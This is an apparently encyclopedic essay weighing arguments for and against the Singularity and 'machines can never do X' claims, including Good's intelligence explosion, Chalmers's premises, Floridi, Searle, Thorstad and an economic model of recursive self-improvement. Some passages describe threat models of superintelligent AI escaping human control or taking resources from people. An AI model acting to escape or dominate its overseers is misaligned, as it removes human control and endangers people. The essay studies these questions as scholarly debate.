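# Arguments against both the Singularity and the claim that machines can never do X

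## What are the two positions, and who set them side by side?

Since the first electronic computers, philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have disagreed about how far machine intelligence can go. Some expect machines to surpass people at every intellectual task and then build still better machines, until people can no longer predict or control what happens, a supposed turning point usually called the Singularity. Others hold that a machine will never be able to think, understand a language, or do some other thing that people do. A few writers reject both views. The best known is Luciano Floridi, for many years a professor of philosophy at Oxford. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), he called the first camp "Singularitarians" and the second "AItheists", and declared both mistaken.

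The ideas are much older than the labels. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". His definition concerns only performance, so the machine need not be conscious or have anything like a human mind. Good was at least as hopeful as he was fearful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. His hope was conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

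Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later used the name "singularity" for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, after which he thought human forecasting would fail. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term. According to Floridi's *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), Kurzweil predicted that by 2045 AI would outstrip the human ability to comprehend and control it. He made such forecasts by extrapolating from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

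Turing gave the opposing claim its general form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), though he did not believe it. The paper goes through the objections he expected to the idea of a thinking machine. Some objectors, he wrote, would grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X". He listed many candidates for X and remarked that people usually offer no support for such statements.

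### The exchange of 2014

Floridi drew up his two camps after a quarrel over a book review. In its issue of 9 October 2014, The New York Review of Books published an essay by the American philosopher John Searle on two new books. One was *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, then also at Oxford, who warned that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. The other was Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*, which argued that digital technology has changed how people see themselves, as three earlier revolutions had. Copernicus removed humanity from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the biological kingdom and Freud from the centre of rationality. Since Turing, people are no longer at the centre of the world of information either. Floridi calls that world the "infosphere" and says people now share it with their devices.

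Searle had reviewed a book of Kurzweil's for the same paper in 1999, and he was famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who handles Chinese characters by rule without understanding any of them. His 2014 essay started instead from a claim about computation. He argued that a person who adds two and two really computes, while a pocket calculator only passes through a series of electrical states that people interpret as a computation. He called the calculator's computation "observer relative", meaning that, like money or marriage, it exists only because conscious beings treat something as such.

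Searle used this argument against both books. He wrote that Bostrom's superintelligent machines would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so he saw no real danger of their rising up and killing people by themselves. In his view, a machine would need consciousness to be truly malicious, though he allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill. Against Floridi, he argued that information also depends on conscious minds and therefore cannot be what reality is basically made of.

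Near the end, however, Searle conceded that an artificial brain might be possible, perhaps in some quite different material, provided that it reproduced whatever causes consciousness in real brains. He compared a computer model of the heart, which pumps nothing, with an artificial heart, which pumps blood and need not be made of muscle. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a post on the blog New Savanna, treated his point about observers as a quibble over words and held that the real question was how much of human biochemistry a mind requires. Searle's "cannot" therefore applies to computers in so far as they merely run programs, rather than to every machine that anyone might build, and this matters for the label Floridi would soon give him.

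Replies to Searle appeared before the magazine's cover date. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), Bill Hibbard argued that Searle was wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar, accepted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that computers have no psychological reality. But he observed that people already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires, and he thought this more dangerous than any future machine with a mind.

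Floridi replied in a letter published in The New York Review of Books. He called Searle's review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" and complained that Searle had attributed to him two views he did not hold. The first was a belief in some unrealistic artificial intelligence. Floridi said he was writing about ordinary artefacts, which outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". The pressing problem, he wrote, was what the human environment increasingly enables digital systems to achieve, not whether they can think or know, "for they cannot". The second view was that the world in itself consists of information. Floridi claimed only that people now conceive of it that way.

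Searle's answer, printed under the letter, passed over the first complaint. He quoted Floridi's sentence that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real" and asked whether Floridi now wished to deny it. Searle said the claim was false if Floridi meant that the world is informational, and trivial if he meant that human conceptions of the world are. Floridi's letter had also credited the fourth revolution to Turing, and Searle replied that he could find nothing in Turing's work remotely like Floridi's views. He did not respond to the statement that computers cannot think, and had no reason to, since he agreed with it. Whether computers think would soon divide Floridi's two camps, but Searle and Floridi gave the same answer to that question.

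### The Singularitarians' three dogmas

A few months later Floridi recast the dispute. His 2015 article appeared in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers, and in it he complained that philosophers reduce everything to pairs of opposites. The debate on AI was his example. Floridi split it into believers and disbelievers in "true AI", by which he meant the kind of machine found in films: HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Data in *Star Trek*, the disembodied Samantha in *Her*. Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner do not qualify. He called the camps "Churches", and he attributed three "dogmas" to the Church of Singularitarians:

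- Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
- Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
- A primary duty of the present generation is to make sure that the Singularity either does not happen or turns out to be benign.

As members Floridi named Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, all of whom had warned in public about advanced AI.

The dogmas are a forecast, an estimate of risk and a statement of duty, so a person can hold some of them without the rest. Good, for example, forecast superintelligence but thought humanity needed it. Someone else might think superintelligence unlikely and still believe that the present generation ought to prepare for it, as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

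Floridi widened the first dogma in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), where Singularitarians believe that artificial ultraintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible" in the future. This version covers the cautious person with the insurance and, read literally, Floridi himself, who grants in the same article that true AI is logically possible. The 2015 version, with its forecast for the foreseeable future, identifies a distinct group much better.

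The 2022 article also treats "true AI" as another name for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many people use "AGI" for a machine that can do most of what people can do, and leave open whether it has a mind. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a far more capable machine of the same sort. Audiences, however, take HAL and Samantha to have minds. An argument that computers will never have minds therefore counts against true AI as films portray it, but it counts against Good's machine only if a machine must have a mind to perform as Good described.

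### The AItheists' chain of inference

Floridi presents the AItheists as people who have overreacted to "all this singularity nonsense". He gives their reasoning as a chain:

1. AI is just computers.
2. Computers are just Turing machines.
3. Turing machines are merely syntactic engines.
4. Syntactic engines cannot think, cannot know and cannot be conscious.
5. So AI does not and cannot exist, it causes no problems, and there is nothing to discuss or worry about.

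A Turing machine is a mathematical model of what any computer does. In his 1950 paper, Turing explained digital computers by asking the reader to picture a human clerk who has an unlimited supply of paper and does calculations by following a book of fixed rules exactly. A Turing machine is essentially the rules, the paper and the marks on it, without the clerk. Turing pointed out that one digital computer, given enough storage and speed and the right program, can mimic any other, which is why the second step covers both phones and supercomputers.

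The third step depends on the clerk being able to apply the rules without knowing what the marks stand for. The clerk only has to tell one mark from another, whether the pages hold a payroll or the positions of the planets. A syntactic engine is a system that handles all its symbols this way, by their form and not their meaning.

Floridi accepts most of the AItheists' argument. He wrote in the *Financial Times* in January 2016 that a Turing machine has no understanding, no consciousness and no intuitions, and "lacks the intelligence even of a mouse". But he rejects the last step, which concludes that AI causes no problems because computers do not think. That would follow only if nothing but thinking things could cause problems, and Floridi argues that unthinking technology is already changing law, work, friendship and politics. He quotes nobody who draws the conclusion he rejects. The one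 living AItheist he names in 2015 is Searle, whose essay fits the description only in part. Searle dismissed the danger of computers setting out to destroy people on their own, which is a much narrower claim than that there is nothing to discuss.

Floridi's portrait of AItheists also includes a second claim, that computers "(still) cannot do something", "the something being a conveniently movable target". This something is Turing's X. "Computers cannot do X" is a different sort of claim from "computers cannot think". If X is a task, such as winning at chess, someone can build a machine and find out. But a win would not settle whether the machine understood the game, and a philosopher can deny that it did while conceding every task on the list.

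### Floridi's verdict

Floridi repeated the argument for wider audiences. The essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), in the online magazine *Aeon*, compares the future of AI to a dark room in which people imagine monsters when they could turn on the light. The 2022 article is a longer version of the same piece. In all of them he concludes that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", where logically possible means only that the idea contains no contradiction. He contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", said by somebody who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being". Both are logically possible, but only the first gives anyone a reason to act. Floridi places true AI in the second category, arguing that nobody knows how to begin engineering it and that people understand very little about how their own brains and intelligence work.

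By 2022 Floridi had become firmer. He held that true AI is possible in the way that a calculation lasting longer than the universe is possible, and that "it is not going to happen". He criticized experts who say "not yet", because a Terminator that was merely some way off would be a reason to panic now. So Floridi, too, says "never" about machines, but he bases the prediction on the state of engineering and brain science, while the AItheist he describes bases it on what a computer is.

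Searle's view is closer to this than the labels suggest. He and Floridi met again in October 2016, at a conference hosted by the New York Review of Books Foundation and the Norwegian foundation Fritt Ord. Tori Aarseth, who covered it for Ny Tid in *Intelligence in the time of the bullshit*, reported that both men accepted that there is no theoretical obstacle to people one day building a thinking, conscious machine, though people would first have to learn how the brain produces consciousness.

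Floridi supports his dismissal of both camps by citing Turing, who called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But Turing took a side in the dispute, predicting in the next sentence that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He had also replaced the question with one he thought an experiment could answer, whether a computer could pass for a human being in typed conversation, and he expected that computers would eventually do well.

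## How does the argument for an intelligence explosion run, and where do philosophers say it fails?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up two sentences of his 1965 paper. Broken into steps, it runs as follows:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
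4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* calls this argument "a simple and elegant proof". The first three steps are close to a proof. An ultraintelligent machine is better at design than people are, so it can design a better machine than any people can design. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it can design a machine better than itself.

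The fourth step does not follow. Good's definition compares the machine only with people. It leaves open whether the second machine will be a better designer than the first, and so whether a third will be better again, as well as how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third is 5 per cent more intelligent than the second, and so on, with the percentage halving each time. Every machine in this endless series is more intelligent than its maker, but none is as much as 22 per cent more intelligent than the first. The argument also slips from what a machine could do, in step 3, to what would happen, in step 4.

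Good thought it only "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but he had no doubt that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion.

A parody shows the gap in Good's argument. The philosopher David Chalmers heard it from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley and printed it in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). It defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubted that anyone knows how to produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who teach 10 per cent better. He also suspected that the capacity of the human brain would set a limit. Designing machines may differ from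 teaching in these respects, as a defender of Good could reply, but no definition of "ultraintelligent" can establish that it does. An intelligence explosion therefore remains possible, but it doesn't follow "unquestionably" from Good's definition.

### Chalmers's three premises

Two years before that reply, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had tried to supply the missing reasons. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human being and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human being. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

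1. Before long, somebody will create AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters", meaning that it holds only if nothing stops the builders from doing what they are able to do. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. This is much slower than the usual picture. Thorstad (2024), for instance, describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that artificial agents will "quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their creators. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter,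 because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence without any machines. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is impressive but far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. He argues that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a successful emulation would count as AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets and by extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence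 evolves must live on a planet where it did, so the fact that it evolved here is weak evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers did not think this objection decisive, but in 2012 he gave evolution a secondary role and rested the premise mainly on emulation.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because people can keep improving a program or a learning procedure after it first works.

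Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Emulation therefore does little to support Chalmers's second premise, although it is the strongest support for his first. Chalmers replies that emulated brains, running on faster hardware or working in large groups, would help people find another method that is extendible. That is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument, and a critic could accept human-level AI through emulation without accepting that step.

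The third premise is Good's step from better machines to an explosion. According to Chalmers, it requires each machine to create a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ, the difference between the first AI+ (AI₁) and its creator (AI₀). If δ is a ratio, these gains compound. With steps of 10 per cent, it takes 49 generations to reach a machine a hundred times as intelligent as AI₀.

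Chalmers gets these steady steps from an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold for one type of machine, over enough generations. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, he restates the argument in terms of a particular ability, such as programming.

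If the thesis fails, Chalmers can still argue from speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that faster computers would design new computers faster. Suppose that human-level machines double their own speed after every two years of work, as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers says that an infinite series is physically impossible, but a great deal of acceleration might happen before the limit is reached. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would, in practice, be close to superintelligent even if it were no more intelligent than its designers.

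### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that every line of the argument held only "absent anything that may get in the way". The published article does define these terms. The second complaint would defeat the argument if Pigliucci described the qualification correctly, because anything will happen if nothing prevents it.

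Chalmers defines a defeater narrowly, as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they already have to create intelligent systems. Examples could include a war, a natural disaster, an energy shortage, a decision not to build the machines, a law against building them, or an AI+ that sees no advantage in creating its own successor. If machines cannot design much better machines, the third premise is false, but that inability is not a defeater. The qualification "absent defeaters" therefore does not make the argument trivial.

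It does, however, keep the conclusion from being a forecast. Chalmers himself thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though he found it far from obvious that any would occur. Cadets and staff at West Point, with whom he discussed the subject, agreed that the United States government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. The philosopher Jesse Prinz expected a disaster to come first. He suggested that if a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and human beings are probably simulations run by superintelligent beings who will destroy them before they become a threat. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers doubted that simulators would have much to fear from simulations left running unobserved. He also noted that such destruction would be a defeater, and so consistent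 with his conclusion.

The people Floridi calls Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future. Chalmers's argument would support that belief only if they shortened his timescale of centuries and added the premise that nobody will stop developing AI.

### The Four Horsemen and the teapot

Floridi does not discuss Chalmers in his 2022 article, but attacks two looser arguments he had met in the press and at conferences. One is that if an ultraintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi fully accepts this conditional, but replies that it is just as true that if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, humanity would be in even deeper trouble. Neither conditional gives anyone a reason to expect the event it describes.

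Floridi is right, and his objection defeats anyone who offers the conditional alone. But it does not apply to Good and Chalmers. Floridi's conditional is that ultraintelligence would lead to trouble for humanity, while theirs are that intelligent machines would lead to more intelligent ones, and Chalmers argues separately that there will be an intelligent machine to start with. Floridi also concedes more than he appears to by accepting his conditional. Searle would have rejected it, since he held that superintelligent computers would pose no danger of turning on people by themselves.

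Other people say only that an artificial ultraintelligence could develop. Floridi responds with Bertrand Russell's example of someone who claims that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to reveal, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. People shouldn't believe this claim, even though nobody could disprove it. Floridi thinks ultraintelligence "could" develop only in the sense that such a teapot could exist, not in the sense that someone living in Japan could experience an earthquake. He asks for evidence from present or foreseeable computer science that ultraintelligence is even remotely plausible. He also recalls a colleague who argued that we should take the Singularity seriously because people once thought flying was impossible. Floridi objects that the same reasoning would support anything, including personal immortality.

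Chalmers's argument for human-level AI rests on more than the absence of a contradiction. Human intelligence exists in a physical organ and was produced by a blind process, whereas there is no trace of the teapot. Similarly, the existence of birds was a better reason to think flying machines possible than the fact that nobody could prove them impossible. The evidence for superintelligence is weaker because we have no example of it. Chalmers says only that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of possible intelligence. He is right, but we can't infer from this whether humans or their machines could become much more intelligent.

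Floridi's better objection is that nobody knows how to begin building true AI. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had made a similar point against Chalmers, arguing that designing a mind beyond the human level would take complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people might copy a brain by brute force and understand it afterwards, or let machine learning or artificial evolution find a different route. Natural evolution produced human minds without any understanding of how they work. Our ignorance is still a reason to doubt forecasts of AI within years, and Chalmers said in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. But it is a much weaker reason to doubt AI within centuries, so the objection makes a near Singularity less likely without refuting the argument for a later one.

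Chalmers and Floridi still disagree about how likely a singularity is. Chalmers holds that even a 1 per cent chance of one within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. Floridi compares this sort of caution to carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires. Both would presumably ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance and take a one-in-ten chance seriously. The teapot comparison can't help us decide where the chance falls between these, because it is apt only if the chance is negligible.

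### Trees, hills and the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research for some fifty years, had a different complaint about how people reach their estimates. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus 2012) takes up an idea that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used against the AI optimists of the 1960s. The first-step fallacy is to treat a limited early success as the start of a path to complete success. A person climbing a hill gets nearer to the sky with every step but will not reach it by continuing to climb.

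Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* gives the better-known version of the objection, which compares AI progress to a monkey climbing a tree. The monkey gets a little nearer the moon but will never land there. Floridi uses the same image and asks how a hostile ultraintelligence is supposed to develop from a computer's ability to park in a tight spot.

Climbing a tree does bring the climber closer to the moon, and progress in AI can likewise be real by some measure and still stop short of the goal. The common inference from "machines keep getting better at tasks" to "machines will become ultraintelligent" is therefore invalid. Forecasts based on Moore's law are especially vulnerable to this objection, because transistor counts measure hardware, and hardware may not be what is missing. Chalmers agreed that hardware trends are a poor guide. He thought the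 main obstacle was software, and he admitted that every approach to AI had gone through bold predictions followed by disappointment.

But the fallacy gives no reason to predict failure either. The small liquid-fuelled rockets of the 1920s got little nearer the moon than a climber in a tall tree, yet they were a first step towards it. To recognise a real first step, one needs some theory of what reaching the goal requires. Dreyfus had such a theory about minds. He held that the researchers of the 1960s had doomed their project by looking for the features, rules and representations that rationalist philosophers believed thought consisted of. That is a reason to expect little from programs built on explicit rules, but it counts for much less against other kinds of machine. Chalmers observed that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system working below the level of symbols, as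 networks of simple connected units do. Chalmers's own argument does not require an AI to follow rules as a 1960s program did.

His later premises are easier to attack. He supports the step from AI to AI+ partly by noting that every computing product is soon replaced by a better one, which is the sort of extrapolation Dreyfus distrusted. In defending the step to AI++, he considers a problem much like Dreyfus's hill, that gradual improvement might reach a local peak where every small change makes the design worse. Chalmers answers that a design can vary in so many ways that some change will usually improve it. Intelligent designers can also practise what he calls "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising design that is very different from the current one and going straight to it. People do invent things in this way. Chalmers thinks it likely, but does not show, that AI+ could do this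 repeatedly, reaching a higher hill each time. The first-step objection makes his conclusion less probable here, though it does not refute it.

### Can a machine without motives do harm?

Searle objected in 2014 that computers, however much they improve, have no motives and so cannot set out to destroy people. He anticipated the reply that only behaviour matters. He agreed that this is true for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes or wins at chess is conscious. But anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence assumes that the malice is real, and Searle held that real malice requires consciousness.

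He supported this by comparing a spell-checking program with human thought. In *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a discussion that a user named Forumite began on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called rgb objected that although a spell-checker plainly differs from a person, this does not show that computational systems could never have psychological states.

Even if Searle is right about malice, the danger that worried his opponents does not involve any, just as a chess program can beat nearly everyone without wishing to. The Singularity Institute, a Californian research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made this point under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It dismissed the idea of resentful robots as science fiction, but worried that human beings need scarce resources to survive and that AIs may have other uses for them. Hibbard made much the same point when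 he replied that the danger lies in behaviour. The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also complained in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle's review scarcely touched Bostrom's ideas.

Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, makes a version of Searle's objection that doesn't depend on malice. He asks on what basis a robot that cannot form its own goals would set out to subjugate mankind, unless its engineers had programmed it to. Bishop accepts Searle's Chinese room argument and thinks that computers will never match the whole human mind, yet he still regards autonomous machines as a danger to human existence. In 2011, two pricing programs competing on Amazon bid up an out-of-print book about flies to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Bishop fears that armed robots on both sides of a border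 could escalate a minor incident in the same mindless way. The Amazon case shows that a machine can do what nobody intended without having a motive, but it involved simple programs, so it does not show that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

An intelligence explosion does not require conscious machines. Chalmers stipulates that only behaviour counts as intelligence in his argument, and he remarks that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defended the likelihood of an explosion, also define intelligence by what machines can do and do not assume consciousness. Searle might still object that a machine without desires would not want to build a successor, and Chalmers lists disinclination as one of his defeaters. But the people running the machine may want the successor, and a program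 can produce an output without wanting to. The objection therefore fails against Good's and Chalmers's arguments. It counts only against a Singularitarian who expects machines to rise up because they hate people, as they do in films.

### The premise that the critics left alone

Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries. By his count, about fifteen favoured the idea of a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it outright. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

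One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, came close to the gap in Good's original argument. He objected that ever smaller improvements reach a limit, so an endless line of better machines need not lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, since each machine in his series exceeds its maker by at least δ. The reply is logically correct, but defining such machines does not show that they will exist. McDermott's doubt then applies to the premise that every machine in the series will create a successor at least δ better than itself, and Chalmers granted that one may question this.

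His reasons for believing it are suggestive at best. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. That is one case, and it compares human beings with each other. Turing also built on other mathematicians' work, so the example does not isolate what his intelligence contributed.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the whole argument might depend on it. If the thesis fails soon after machines overtake people, the result is AI+ without AI++, meaning machines somewhat better than the best human designers but no explosion. Whether that would happen depends on how much additional progress better researchers actually make and on whether each further improvement becomes harder to find, which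 conceptual analysis cannot settle.

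## Would AI that improves AI speed up or slow down?

Singularitarians often support their forecasts with a curve that has risen exponentially for decades. Floridi answers with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and more than 30 in 2014, so if the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential at first can follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply, then slows and flattens. Floridi suggests AI could easily do the same.

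Growth in a finite world has to stop somewhere, but this matters to the argument only if we know roughly where. We can guess the limit for turkeys, because their legs can carry only so much weight. Nobody knows the limit for AI, and the growth curve gives little warning of it. On the standard sigmoid, the logistic curve, something that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its original percentage rate, even though it has just over three doublings left.

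According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks AI progress is unlikely to follow an S-curve because no flattening is visible so far. But hardly any flattening would be visible even if the ceiling were only three doublings away. Floridi's example of the turkeys shows that exponential growth can stop, but it gives no reason to think that AI will stop improving before it overtakes people rather than long afterwards. To argue that it will stop before then, a sceptic needs reasons to expect the work of improving AI to slow down.

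### Harder problems and more researchers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. In one model of that growth, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. World population seemed to grow this way for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 had it becoming infinite by 2026. But by 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

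Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. That is a fair demand to make of Bostrom, who thought superintelligence would probably emerge within minutes, months or at most years of machines reaching the human level. Chalmers allowed decades, so his claim needs much less evidence. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which is ordinary exponential growth at a constant percentage rate.

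Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He doesn't think that AI researchers would escape this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make, whoever is looking. He allows only that they would cope better with the growing mass of knowledge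 a researcher has to master.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) accepts Bloom's findings but argues that steps can come faster even if each takes more work than the last, provided the amount of work done in a year grows quickly enough. Printing and digital networks helped by letting more people work in parallel and sparing them from repeating others' work.

The chip figures illustrate the reply. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew eighteenfold in the same period, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If the supply of researchers had grown as fast as the transistor count, progress in chips would have sped up enormously. The supply of human researchers could not grow that fast, but an AI that does research would add to the supply,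 which makes Thorstad's evidence less damaging than it first appears.

The same point affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's model. In that model, the rate at which a machine improves is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of additional intelligence. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which he supports by supposing that computers have doubled in capacity every eighteen months on roughly constant effort. Thorstad rightly replies that the effort was far from constant, but he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling, and a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per transistor fell steeply. With the corrected figure, Bostrom's model would still produce hyperbolic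 growth, only more slowly, as long as intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors.

Thorstad has a better objection to that last assumption. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

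Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, though. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player should score ten times as many points as the weaker one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred times as many. If a player's rating rises steadily, the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's therefore rises exponentially. Neither the rating nor the ratio measures how much better a machine has become at AI research, which is what an intelligence explosion depends on. Counting something closer to research is more useful than measuring intelligence.

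### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard way of doing this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. By one measure A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because training a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early language model, came to need 1/700 of the computing power. If L is the amount of research effort, then:

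growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to have more researchers at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

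growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, better software grows faster, and if λ is smaller, it grows more slowly. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r, which is roughly the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Self-improvement accelerates if r is above 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, three values of β give very different futures:

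| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.81 times | 56 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.23 times | about 30 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would take about 64 months in total. As with Solomonoff's ever faster computers, the model must break down before then. In the last row, growth never stops, but the tenth doubling alone takes six and a half years.

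Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, because β is always above zero. Thorstad's evidence about drugs, crops and chips therefore cannot show by itself that self-improvement would slow down. A sceptic has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI adds to research effort, and a Singularitarian has to show the opposite, which Good assumed.

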